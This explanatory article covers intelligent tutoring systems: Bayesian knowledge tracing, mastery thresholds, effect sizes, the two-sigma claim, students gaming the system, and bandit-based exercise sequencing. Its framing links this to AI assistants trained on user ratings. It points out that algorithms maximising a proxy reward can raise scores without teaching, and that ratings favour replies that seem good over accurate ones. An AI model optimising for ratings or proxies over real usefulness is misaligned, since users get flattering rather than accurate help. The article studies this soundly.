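# Test scores versus learning in intelligent tutoring, and what they say about assistants trained on user ratings

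## Tutoring systems and the measures they are judged by

An intelligent tutoring system is software that models what a student knows, helps while the student works on a problem, and chooses later problems accordingly. Researchers began building such systems in the 1970s, mostly for subjects in which a solution breaks into steps, such as algebra, physics, database queries and electronics repair. Earlier teaching programs, known as computer-assisted instruction, presented a short block of material, asked a question and marked the answer. An intelligent tutor, like a human one, helps learners in the middle of a problem rather than only after they have recorded a solution. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016), a review of trials, used this difference as one of its criteria for what counted as intelligent tutoring.

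### Inside a tutoring system

Every such system needs a model of the subject. Aleven (2010) describes it as a detailed specification of the skills that the tutor targets, which can also serve as the working program behind the tutoring. A skill here, called a knowledge component in the literature, is the smallest unit of knowledge that the tutor tracks, such as subtracting the same number from both sides of an equation. Designers decide how finely to divide algebra into skills, but they can check their choices against data. VanLehn (2006), in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, gives the example of a student who needs 50 seconds the first time a skill comes up, then 25, 12, 6 and 3. If the times for a supposed skill vary erratically instead of falling smoothly, the designers have probably grouped the wrong pieces of knowledge together or split them in the wrong place.

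VanLehn calls the model of the student "a fancy grade book". In many systems, it stores an estimate, for each skill, of the probability that the student will apply that skill when a problem requires it. The software often updates these estimates with a statistical method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. The estimates can also be used to predict a test score. If a question requires three skills, and the student has a 0.9 probability of applying each, the chance of a right answer is roughly 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%.

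Tutoring systems use these models in two loops. The inner loop runs once for each step within a problem and gives feedback and hints. The outer loop runs once for each problem and picks the next one.

Suppose a high-school student is using the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used system of this kind in 2006. The screen shows a problem, a window for solving equations, and a bar for each skill in the current unit. The problem comes down to 2 + 3x = 20, and the student types 5x = 20. Before the lesson, a solver in the software worked the problem in every acceptable way and also applied some deliberately faulty rules that imitate common mistakes. The software compares the student's line with all of these results and marks it wrong because it matches a faulty rule that adds the 2 to the 3, although the 3 multiplies x.

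After a second wrong attempt, the tutor gives hints. In the sequence VanLehn sketches for this error, the early hints ask whether it was right to add 2 and 3 and explain that multiplication comes before addition. Later hints suggest subtracting 2 from both sides, and the last gives the line to type, 3x = 20 − 2. The student types it and goes on to x = 6.

The outer loop then chooses the next problem. It compares the skills each problem exercises with the estimates of the student's mastery, and picks a problem with a few skills the student has yet to master, perhaps 4 + 5x = 29. When all the bars have turned gold, the student moves to the next unit. A rule that maps a student's record to the next exercise is called a sequencing policy. Other tutors use simpler ones. Andes, a physics tutor, lets students choose from a menu. AutoTutor, which teaches through typed conversation, follows a fixed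 order. Sherlock, built for Air Force technicians, keeps them at one level of difficulty until they have mastered it.

All of this depends on what the student types, which is only a loose guide to what the student is thinking. A student who enters x = 4 for the equation 3(x − 3) = 3 may have multiplied out the bracket, divided both sides by 3, or tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Some students avoid working out a step by guessing rapidly until the software accepts an answer, or by clicking straight through to the last hint and copying it. Designers then have to decide whether a step completed with help is evidence that the student has learned something or that the student lacked the knowledge.

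### Five measures of one lesson

There are at least five ways to judge how the algebra lesson went. *Practice performance* is how well the student did during the lesson, with hints available, measured by steps right at the first attempt, time taken and help used. In a *test straight after instruction*, the student attempts similar equations the same afternoon without hints. In a *delayed test*, the student attempts them again weeks or months later. A *transfer test* requires the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form, such as working out how far a passenger can ride for $20 in a taxi that charges $2 plus $3 a mile. The *student's own rating* is the student's judgment of how good the lesson was or how much it taught.

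Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning, which these measures mix together. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what an observer can measure during instruction or immediately afterwards, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support later recall and transfer. Practice scores and same-afternoon tests therefore measure performance, so measuring learning requires a later test or different problems.

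The distinction matters because the measures don't always rise and fall together. In a 1929 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, William Krueger had two groups study lists of words until they could recall every one. One group then stopped, while the other continued for the same number of trials again. A test at the stopping point would have given both groups full marks, but the group that continued remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. In a 1969 study of ladder climbing, people who rested more than they practised climbed more rungs during training than people who got little rest. After a delay, the group that got little rest had caught up, so judging the two schedules by training scores would have been misleading.

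In 1991 the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* warned trainers that someone who meets a high standard at the end of a course may fail to meet it some months later, or on an altered version of the task. Students' own ratings have the same problem. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, learners tend to treat their current performance as a sign of how much they have learned, and so may come to prefer the worse of two ways of studying. This gives some reason to expect ratings to follow practice performance more closely than they follow delayed test results, though how closely has to be measured.

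### Effect size

Trials use different tests with different scales, so researchers convert results into a common unit, the effect size:

effect size = (mean score of the taught group − mean score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. *What Effect Size Is and Why It Is Important* (Coe, 2002) describes an experiment in which 38 children heard a story and answered 20 questions about it, half the children at 9 a.m. and half at 3 p.m. The afternoon group averaged 17.9 and the morning group 15.2, with an SD of 3.3. The effect size is (17.9 − 15.2) / 3.3, or about 0.8 SD.

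Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are easier to picture as percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th, 0.5 SD to the 69th, and 1 SD to the 84th. The percentile gain depends on where the student starts. Lipsey and colleagues (2012), in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, show that 0.5 SD lifts a student at the 5th percentile only to the 13th.

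Effect sizes can also mislead because they divide the gain by the standard deviation (SD) of students' scores. A gain of 3 points is 0.3 SD among students whose scores have an SD of 10, but 0.2 SD in a more varied group with an SD of 15. Trials that recruit students with similar scores therefore tend to report larger effects.

Many readers judge effect sizes by a scale that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The scale fits education badly. Lipsey and colleagues found that effects on standardised reading and mathematics tests rarely reach 0.30 SD, so 0.25 is a large effect on such a test. Kraft (2020) cites an average of 0.06 SD across 141 large randomised trials in the United States and Britain. An effect size also describes one test at one moment, and it doesn't show how long after the lesson students took the test or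 how closely the test resembled the lesson.

### Bloom's two-sigma claim

Tutoring research took its ambition from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (sigmas), enough to move an average student to the 98th percentile. Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so he challenged researchers to find something cheaper that came close. Software was an obvious candidate. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, cited Bloom's figure when they presented the human tutor as the field's model, and by 2001 Corbett was writing that computer tutors were "solving the two sigma problem". In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, was still using Bloom's figure to promote an AI tutor, in a talk titled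 "The Two Sigma Solution".

Bloom's evidence came from the doctoral dissertations of Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), an article in Education Next, revisits both and describes small but well-designed experiments. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to ordinary whole-class teaching, mastery learning, or tutoring. The pupils studied probability or cartography for three weeks, topics chosen because they were new to them, and then took a test on that material. The tutored pupils did outscore the whole-class group by about two standard deviations.

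But the tutored pupils had received much more than a tutor. Those who scored below 80% on a unit quiz in Anania's study, or 90% in Burke's, got corrective feedback and then took a second quiz. Burke estimated that this extra work added about an hour of instruction each week. The mastery-learning group also had feedback and retesting, but no tutors. Kulik and Fletcher put the gain from the mastery program at 1.2 SD and the further gain from adding tutors at 0.8 SD; von Hippel splits the total as 1.1 and 0.9. No group had tutors without the mastery program, so the studies did not measure the effect of tutoring alone. It is hard to attribute even the 0.8 SD to the tutors' attention, because the tutors had training and coaching that the other teachers lacked.

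The measured effect of tutoring also depends on the test. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the studies' own researchers, and 0.27 SD on broader standardised tests. The extra 0.8 or 0.9 SD from Bloom's tutors looks typical of results on the narrow tests.

Other reviews of human tutoring also find average effects far below two sigma. Kulik and Fletcher compare five reviews, whose averages range from 0.30 to 0.79 SD, with a median of 0.40. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies reached two standard deviations. Some of this evidence was published before Bloom's paper. His own table included an estimate of 0.40 SD from a colleague's summary of the research, under the narrower label of peer and cross-age remedial tutoring.

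Two sigma was a poor estimate of how much a human tutor adds, and it led a generation of researchers to expect too much. The benefit is much smaller, so software can match it more easily. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* concludes that human tutors and one class of tutoring systems behave in similar ways and are about equally effective.

### Proxies, rewards and Goodhart's law

A school wants students to leave the algebra lesson able to solve such equations next year, alone and in unfamiliar kinds of problems. Tutoring software has to choose the next exercise before that result can be measured, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result they want. When they build an algorithm to maximize a number, that number is called its reward, and it is nearly always a proxy.

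Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure that tracks a goal well may track it less well once people try to raise the measure itself. Suppose past records show that students who got more steps right in practice also did better in the final exam, so a designer makes the share of correct steps the reward. The program can offer a review problem, which the student will get right 95% of the time but learn little from, or a new problem, which the student will get right 60% of the time but learn much more from. An algorithm that maximizes only the chance that the next answer is correct will always choose the review problem. Practice scores then rise while the student learns less, and practice scores predict exam results less well, even though nobody has cheated and the code has no bug.

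The law describes a tendency, and some proxies stay more reliable than others, depending on whether the actions that raise them also serve the goal. Extra practice on a weak skill might raise all five measures, whereas a more generous hint could raise the practice score alone. How optimising one of these measures affects the others is an empirical question, and tutoring is a good place to study it because researchers can take the software away and give the student a test.

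AI assistants raise a similar question because companies train them partly on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. They often use these ratings to train a reward model, which learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and then use that model to train the assistant. Like a student's opinion of a lesson just after it ends, a rating reflects what seemed good at the time, which may not match what proves accurate or useful later.

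## How mastery learning decides that a skill is known

In ordinary teaching, a class spends a fixed time on a topic, and students finish it knowing different amounts. In mastery learning, each student instead practises a skill until reaching a set level, however long that takes. Bloom set out the idea in 1968, and the school programmes that followed used cycles of study and quizzes, as in the two-sigma experiments. The programmes generally raised scores, though the size of the gain depends a good deal on the type of test.

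Tutoring software doesn't need the quizzes, because every step of a problem already tests the student. In the cognitive tutors developed at Carnegie Mellon University, students keep solving problems in a section until the software estimates, for each skill in the section, a probability of at least 0.95 that they know it. This cutoff is called the mastery threshold.

The usual way to compute the probability that a student knows a skill is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. Newer models predict students' answers better, but *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) points out that many working systems keep the old one because teachers can make sense of its estimates.

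### Four parameters and an update

The model makes a drastic simplification, which is that a student either has learned a skill or has not. (For a 2025 trial in Taipei, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this with a continuous measure.) The software cannot observe which is true, so it keeps a probability and revises it after every attempt. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, give the four parameters it needs for each skill:

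- **Initial knowledge** is the probability that the student knows the skill before the first problem.
- **Learning** is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at any one opportunity to use it.
- **Guess** is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the step right anyway.
- **Slip** is the probability that a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong.

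Suppose a skill has initial knowledge 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1, and 100 students meet it for the first time. Thirty of them know it, and 27 of those get the step right while three slip. Of the 70 who don't know it, 14 guess correctly. So 27 of the 41 students who answer correctly know the skill, which means a student who answers correctly has a 0.66 chance of knowing it.

The same reasoning works for any current estimate P. It is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

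after a right answer, P(known) = P × (1 − slip) / (P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess)

after a wrong answer, P(known) = P × slip / (P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess))

The student may also have learned something from the attempt, so the software then adds a learning step:

new P = P(known) + (1 − P(known)) × learning

In the example, this raises the estimate from 0.66 to 0.69. The learning step is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. If the student gets the second problem wrong, the estimate falls from 0.69 to 0.30, close to where it began.

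If the student instead gets three problems right in a row, the estimate passes 0.95 and the tutor moves on. But suppose the step offers only two options, so that someone who knows nothing is right half the time. The true guess rate is then 0.5, and the same three answers justify much less confidence:

| Right answers in a row | Estimate with guess 0.2 | Estimate with guess 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
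| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With a guess rate of 0.5, the student would need six right answers in a row to pass the threshold. If the tutor's guess rate is wrongly set to 0.2, it will end practice after three, when there is still about a one in five chance that the student doesn't know the skill.

### Where the parameters come from

Some systems don't estimate the parameters. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard settings for every skill in TutorShop, a platform for such tutors, as 0.25 for initial knowledge, 0.2 for learning, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for slip. With those values, too, three right answers in a row are enough to count the skill as known.

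Other developers fit the parameters to logs of earlier students' answers, but very different values can fit the same average results. With the parameters in the worked example, 41% of students get a step right the first time, and the share climbs towards 90% with practice. A set in which 46% of students know the skill at the outset and nobody ever guesses correctly produces exactly the same curve. Under this second set, a single right answer proves that the student knows the skill.

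Researchers have argued about how serious this is. According to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), Beck and Chang first pointed out that different parameters could give identical predictions, and Doroudi and Brunskill later proved that, under mild conditions, enough data determines the parameters. For example, the two parameter sets above predict the same average curve, but after a correct first answer one predicts a 68% chance of a second correct answer and the other 90%, so individual students' records can distinguish them.

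Doroudi and Brunskill thought the real problem was that students don't learn in quite the way the model assumes, and that the values that best fit their answers may not mean what their names suggest. For instance, a fit might produce a slip rate above one half, which would imply that students who know a skill usually get it wrong. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues kept the guess and slip rates below 0.3. That limit is sensible for typed answers but too low for a question with two options, where a guess is right half the time.

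The way designers divide a subject into skills can also distort the parameters. Corbett and colleagues found an example in an algebra tutor, where each problem about a cannonball asked students to work out its height at two different times. When they treated both questions as practice of one skill, the estimated chance of learning it at each opportunity was 0.44. The estimate was 0.22 for the first question alone and 0.94 for the second, where students could simply repeat what they had just done. Combining the questions therefore doubled the estimated chance of learning the harder skill.

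### Predicted and actual test scores

The natural check on all this is to take the tutor away and give students a test. In Corbett and Anderson's 1995 study, 25 students worked through five sections of a tutor for the programming language Lisp. They continued in each section until they had passed the threshold on every skill, and they took three tests along the way, with exercises just like the tutor's. Corbett and colleagues reprint the results:

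| | Predicted score | Actual score | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 94% | 88% | 0.24 |
| Test 2 | 89% | 81% | 0.36 |
| Test 3 | 86% | 81% | 0.66 |

The predictions were close on average but always too high. They were less useful for telling students apart, at least at first. The first test was easy and students scored similarly, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores was not significantly different from zero. Only the correlation on the third test was clearly reliable.

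Of the students who worked to the threshold, 56% scored 90% or better, compared with 24% of a second group who did only the 38 required problems. But the mastery group also solved an average of 29 more problems, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from choosing the right problems and how much from doing more of them.

Researchers ran follow-up studies to find out why the predicted test scores were too high. Loss of motivation was an unlikely reason, since the students who fell furthest short of their predicted scores spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting was also unlikely, because the size of the error was unrelated to how long ago students had covered the material. The researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. In their example, a student picks whichever operator the on-screen skill display has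 not yet ticked off. This produces right answers and raises the tutor's estimate of the student's knowledge, but it is useless on a test.

Students with a weak grasp of the underlying facts about Lisp were the most prone to this. The researchers therefore added feedback on those facts to the tutor and compared it with the standard version. The tutor judged that both groups had mastered the same skills after almost the same number of problems, 39 with the new feedback and 40 without. On the test that followed, students who had received the new feedback averaged 96% and the others 86%. Nine in ten of the first group scored at least 90%, compared with half of the second.

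### Forgetting and the choice of threshold

Those tests came soon after the lessons. Over longer periods, the standard model has a more basic problem because it doesn't account for forgetting. It treats a learned skill as permanently known, so an estimate of 0.98 in September is still 0.98 in March.

One response is to require more practice before students move on. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues describe an experiment with this approach in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (2025). The experiment took place in ALEKS, a commercial system with over 7 million users that uses a points rule instead of Bayesian knowledge tracing. A student who makes no mistakes needs three right answers under the stricter version of the rule and two under the looser one. From April 2023 to November 2024, ALEKS randomly assigned one version or the other to a small share of topics,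 and later added questions on those topics to routine assessments.

The stricter rule required about two more actions per topic, 7.4 against 5.4. After several weeks, it had raised students' chance of a right answer by less than two percentage points. By then, students under either rule were getting only about 60% of questions right on topics the system had recorded as mastered. Students whose first attempt at a topic was wrong gained more from the extra practice, over four percentage points at the peak, but that advantage also shrank with time.

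Zhang and colleagues are more favourable to strict thresholds. They studied Rori, a mathematics tutor that children in several African countries use over WhatsApp, and compared students' mastery estimates at the end of one lesson with their scores in the next. Students who finished at 0.98 or above got 83% right in the next lesson, and those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98 got 69%. The gap fell to about four percentage points once the researchers allowed for differences among students and lessons, so most of the raw difference seems to reflect which students reach 0.98. Nobody assigned students to stop at one level or the other, so even the four points may not be an effect of the extra practice. The ALEKS experiment is better evidence about that effect, although it measured memory for the same topic and not readiness for a new one.

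A threshold such as 0.95 is also stricter in some models than in others. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied 12 thresholds to six models, using records from four teaching systems. With a threshold of 0.80 on data from ASSISTments, an American mathematics tutor, Bayesian knowledge tracing would have let students move on in 89% of cases, while a neural network called deep knowledge tracing would have done so in 11%.

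The neural network estimates the chance that the next answer will be right. In the worked example, a student who certainly knows the skill still slips one time in ten, so that chance never exceeds 0.9. If a developer replaced the old model with a perfect predictor of answers and left the threshold at 0.95, every student would stay on that skill forever.

Meng and colleagues also found that raising the threshold could make the students who passed look better prepared only because fewer and stronger students passed. In the most extreme case, students in the top quarter on earlier work were 3.26 times as likely to reach the threshold as students in the bottom quarter. A school that judged the threshold by how well students did after passing it would overlook those who had not yet reached it.

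### Too much practice and too little

Even a perfect estimate of which skills a student knows wouldn't give every student the right amount of practice, because most problems exercise several skills at once. A student who needs work on one skill has to practice the others again too.

Xia and colleagues measured the result in records from 164 middle-school students who used an equation-solving tutor. They counted a step as over-practice if the predicted error rate for its skill was already below 5%. On average, students did 18 steps that involved simplifying a division, and nearly 10 of those were over-practice. But they averaged only about one step on combining terms that contain the variable, and under 7% of them mastered that skill. Beck and Rodrigo found similar over-practice in a tutor for drawing scatterplots, where few students were still working towards mastery by the ninth practice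 opportunity.

Cutting over-practice seems to do little harm. In an earlier study of a geometry tutor, reviewed by Matayoshi and colleagues, students whose practice followed a better-fitted model spent less time learning. They scored slightly lower two weeks later, but the difference could have been due to chance. Xia and colleagues suggest ending a problem early once the student has mastered every skill in the remaining steps. This cut over-practice by about a third in simulations, but the simulations didn't account for students getting bored or discouraged when only the hard parts are left.

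Too little practice has a simpler cause, which is limited school time. Students in the Lisp studies could take as long as they needed. High-school students had the algebra tutor for 25 to 45 hours a year and a syllabus to finish, so the designers capped the number of problems in each section. Students "graduated" if they mastered every skill and were "promoted" if they reached the cap first. Corbett and colleagues report that at the main research school in Pittsburgh, an average of 18% of students graduated from each section and the other 82% were promoted without mastering every skill.

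### Wheel-spinning

Without a cap on practice, some students would never move on from a skill. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong, of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, called this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after 10 opportunities to practise it without reaching mastery. Treating each student's work on one skill as a case, they found wheel-spinning in about 31% of the cases they examined in an algebra Cognitive Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments.

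Bayesian knowledge tracing implies that every student eventually learns a skill with enough practice, because its learning parameter is a fixed chance of learning it at each opportunity. With the values in the worked example, 24% of students would still not know the skill after 10 opportunities, and only 3% after 30. But a student who can't solve 3x = 18 because they don't understand division may learn nothing more from a thirtieth equation. When the estimate of the student's knowledge stays low, the tutor assigns another problem of the same kind.

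Software can spot wheel-spinning without much difficulty. Gong (2014), in *Student Modeling in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, built a detector that picked it out early from information that most tutors already record. Knowing what to do next is harder, since the tutor has usually offered all the help it has. ALEKS suggests that a student try another topic after five wrong answers in a row. This saves time, but the student still can't do the first topic.

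### Gaming the system

Other students get through by guessing rapidly or copying the last hint. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues called this "gaming the system" and measured how it related to learning. According to *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on the research, they had originally set out to study off-task behaviour in general.

Two observers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots. They observed one student at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order, using peripheral vision so that the student wouldn't notice. They sorted each of their 563 observations into one of six categories, such as working, off-topic chat, or gaming the system. Students spent 3% of the time gaming and 11% chatting off-topic, and the observers saw 24% of students game at least once. *Why Students Engage in Gaming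 the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system.

Gaming was rare, but it was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour. Its correlation with final test scores was −0.38, about as strong as the 0.32 correlation between those scores and what students knew beforehand. The correlation for off-task chat was −0.19, which could have been chance. If lost time were the whole explanation, chatting should have hurt learning at least as much as gaming.

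But students who gamed frequently also started out behind. The eight who gamed most averaged 8% on the test before the lesson and 44% after it. Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 students whom the observers never saw gaming and who had started equally low, at 7%, but averaged 68% after the lesson. The gap is large, but with only eight students in the gaming group, it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The study also doesn't show whether gaming prevented learning or whether students gamed because they were already unable to follow the lesson.

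Later researchers replaced the observers with software that detects gaming from records of students' clicks. These detectors don't always work in new settings. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* applied an established detector to experiments with an algebra tutor and found no association between detected gaming and learning. The paper suggests that behaviour that looks like gaming on one kind of problem may be normal on another, and proposes measuring how far each student departs from what is usual in that context. The 2004 correlation therefore describes one unit in one tutor, and other tutors need their own measurements.

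Gaming doesn't necessarily inflate the estimate. If the software counts a step with a hint as a wrong answer, as Xia and colleagues did in their analysis, copying hints lowers the student's estimate. But copying hints still finishes the problem, and in a class where most students move on by reaching the cap, finishing problems is enough to move on.

Designers have tried several ways to reduce gaming. In the high-school algebra tutor, the last hint often stopped short of the answer, so that students would have to ask the teacher. In *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Walonoski (2005) used on-screen displays. In a 2006 experiment, Ryan Baker and co-workers added an animated character that showed displeasure when students gamed and gave them extra exercises on the steps they had skipped. Students gamed less, and those who received many of the extra exercises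 learned considerably more than frequent gamers usually did.

Students adapt too. In a practice system called Kupei, some students ran through every problem set just to collect the answers. Others quit a set halfway and came back to enter answers they had already seen. The designers responded by limiting students to 15 problems per topic per day.

### Rewarding the estimate

So far, the tutor has used the estimate only to decide when to stop. A designer could also make it the reward for an algorithm that chooses the problems. Whether this is safe depends on the model's accuracy and the exact form of the reward.

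If the parameters are right, an algorithm can't raise the average estimate without teaching. In the worked example, a new student has a 41% chance of getting the first problem right, which would take the estimate to 0.69, and a 59% chance of getting it wrong, which would take it to 0.15. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.37, which is the original 0.30 plus the 0.07 that the model adds for learning. Easier or harder questions would change how far apart the two estimates are, but not their average.

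If the tutor assumes a guess rate of 0.2 and the true rate is 0.5, students answer correctly more often than the model predicts, and the average estimate after one problem is 0.48, although only 37% of students know the skill. An algorithm that could choose between typed answers and two-option questions, and applied the same guess rate to both, would get higher estimates by choosing two-option questions. A student who knows nothing and learns nothing has a 0.8% chance of getting three typed answers right in a row, at a guess rate of 0.2, and a 12.5% chance with two-option questions.

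Even when every parameter is correct, the form of the reward can lead the algorithm to choose problems that teach little. Suppose the algorithm earns a point each time a skill passes 0.95 and looks only one problem ahead. A student has one skill at 0.94 and another at 0.30. A problem on the first skill has an 86% chance of earning the point, and a problem on the second has none, so the algorithm will pick the first. The student has a 0.6% chance of learning something new from that problem, compared with 7% from a problem on the second skill.

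## How bandits and reinforcement learning choose the next exercise

The algorithm chose the nearly mastered skill over the weak one because of two design choices: what earned a point and how far ahead it planned. Since the 1960s, researchers have described such choices with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.

### Sequencing as a decision process

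The model has five parts. In an algebra tutor they might be:

| Part | Symbol | Meaning in the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | Which skills the student knows |
| Actions | A | The exercises the tutor can give |
| Transitions | T(s′ given s, a) | The chance that exercise a moves the student from state s to state s′ |
| Reward | R(s, a) | The points for giving exercise a in state s |
| Horizon | H | How many exercises there is time for |

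A sequencing policy names an action for every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the whole horizon, and an algorithm can find it by working backwards from the last exercise. If V(s) is the most reward it can expect from state s onwards, then

V(s) = the largest value, over all exercises a, of R(s, a) + the average of V(s′)

The average is weighted by the chance of reaching each state s′, and V(s′) is calculated with one exercise fewer to go.

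Suppose a student who can't divide has time for two more exercises, and the algorithm earns one point if the student can solve equations at the end. An exercise on division has a 0.8 chance of teaching division. An exercise on equations has a 0.6 chance of teaching equations to a student who can divide, but only a 0.1 chance with one who can't. An algorithm that looks one exercise ahead will choose equations, because only that exercise could earn the point immediately. If it fails, the algorithm will choose equations again, which gives the student a 19% chance overall of learning them. An algorithm that looks two exercises ahead will start with division, which earns no points, and then move to equations. This raises the student's chance of learning equations to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%.

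In 1960 Ronald Howard published a founding text on Markov decision processes and a two-page article proposing that computers could work out a sequence of lessons for each student. Two years later his doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried the idea on real students with a teaching machine whose policy changed as it collected data.

### When the state is hidden

The example treats it as known that the student can't divide. A real tutor has only the student's answers to go on, and guesses and slips make them unreliable. This makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which each hidden state produces observations with certain probabilities. Smallwood's student Edward Sondik wrote the first formal treatment of planning in such processes, and credited the teaching problem with prompting the work.

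The tutor has to choose exercises based on a belief, which is a probability for each state the student might be in. The running estimate in Bayesian knowledge tracing is a simple belief, and the method lacks only an explicit reward.

When a student's knowledge is hidden, a short quiz may be worth the time even if it teaches nothing, because the answer helps the tutor decide whether to move on. Hidden states also make planning much harder. Twenty skills that a student either knows or doesn't know can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a belief assigns a probability to each one. Exact planning is generally infeasible, so designers track each skill separately, look only one or two exercises ahead, or give the algorithm very few actions to choose from.

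All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Reinforcement learning methods find a good policy from data when they aren't. *Model-based* methods fit a model of how students learn and then use it to plan. *Model-free* methods adjust the policy directly according to which choices earned reward. Either kind can work offline, from old records, or online, while students are using the system. An online algorithm must sometimes choose exercises that don't have the highest estimated reward, since otherwise it would never collect the data needed to correct its estimates.

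Learning a policy directly from students requires data from many of them. *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that needed about 1,000 learners to settle on an effective policy for just 12 educational resources. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), the online policy was still changing when the first study ended, so the researchers extracted a fixed policy from the data for their next experiment. Fitting a model of students first makes better use of scarce data, but the policy may exploit the model's errors.

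### ZPDES, a bandit that rewards improvement

A bandit algorithm avoids most of these difficulties by doing without a model of the student. It is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and treats each type of exercise as a machine. The tutor is like a gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best and has to divide a limited budget between trying machines and playing the best one found so far.

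*Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2013) describes a bandit-based tutor for French children aged seven and eight who were learning to break numbers into parts by paying for things. The screen shows an object with a price, and the child drags notes and coins from a wallet to match it. Some prices, such as 5, match a single coin or note, while others, such as 8, take several. Other settings add cents, ask the child to give change, or replace euros with tokens.

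Their algorithm is called ZPDES. ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks slightly beyond what a learner can manage alone. An expert specifies which exercises are in the zone at first and how the zone changes as the child succeeds. The algorithm chooses only among those exercises, so it doesn't have to try every exercise and children don't jump suddenly from very easy ones to very hard ones.

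Its reward is recent success minus earlier success. For each type of exercise, the algorithm takes the last d answers, scores each as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and splits them into an older and a newer half:

r = (share right in the newer half) − (share right in the older half)

Suppose d is eight and a child's answers are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The child got a quarter of the older half right and all of the newer half, so the reward is 0.75. Eight right answers would give a reward of 0, because the child has stopped improving, and so would eight wrong answers. The tutor therefore moves away from exercises the child can already do and those the child can't yet begin to do. Unlike an algorithm rewarded for correct answers, it gets no reward for endless review questions.

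After each exercise, the algorithm updates a weight for that type of exercise:

new weight = β × old weight + η × r

Here β controls how long old rewards count and η how much the latest one counts. It then chooses the next exercise at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights:

chance of exercise a = (1 − γ) × (weight of a / total weight) + γ / (number of exercises in the zone)

The exploration rate, γ, guarantees that every exercise in the zone keeps some chance of selection. To see how the tutor moves on, take three types of exercise, each with a starting weight of 0.2. Set β and η to 0.5 and γ to 0.2, which are values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The child has just given the eight answers above on one type and gets every later exercise of that type right:

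| Answers so far on this type | Reward | Weight | Chance that the tutor picks it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 45% |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 42% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.15 | 29% |
| 13 | 0 | 0.08 | 20% |

The algorithm favours an exercise while the child is improving at it and gradually drops it once the improvement stops. It does this without being given a definition of mastery or a model of how children learn arithmetic.

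The reward still has weaknesses. It measures improvement in practice performance, so a child who is only getting used to dragging coins across a screen will also appear to make progress. It is also noisy, since a child who learns nothing and has a steady one in two chance of being right will produce a reward of 0.5 or more about one time in seven. If a child forgets a skill and four right answers are followed by four wrong ones, the reward is −1, and the tutor chooses that skill less often just when the child needs to review it.

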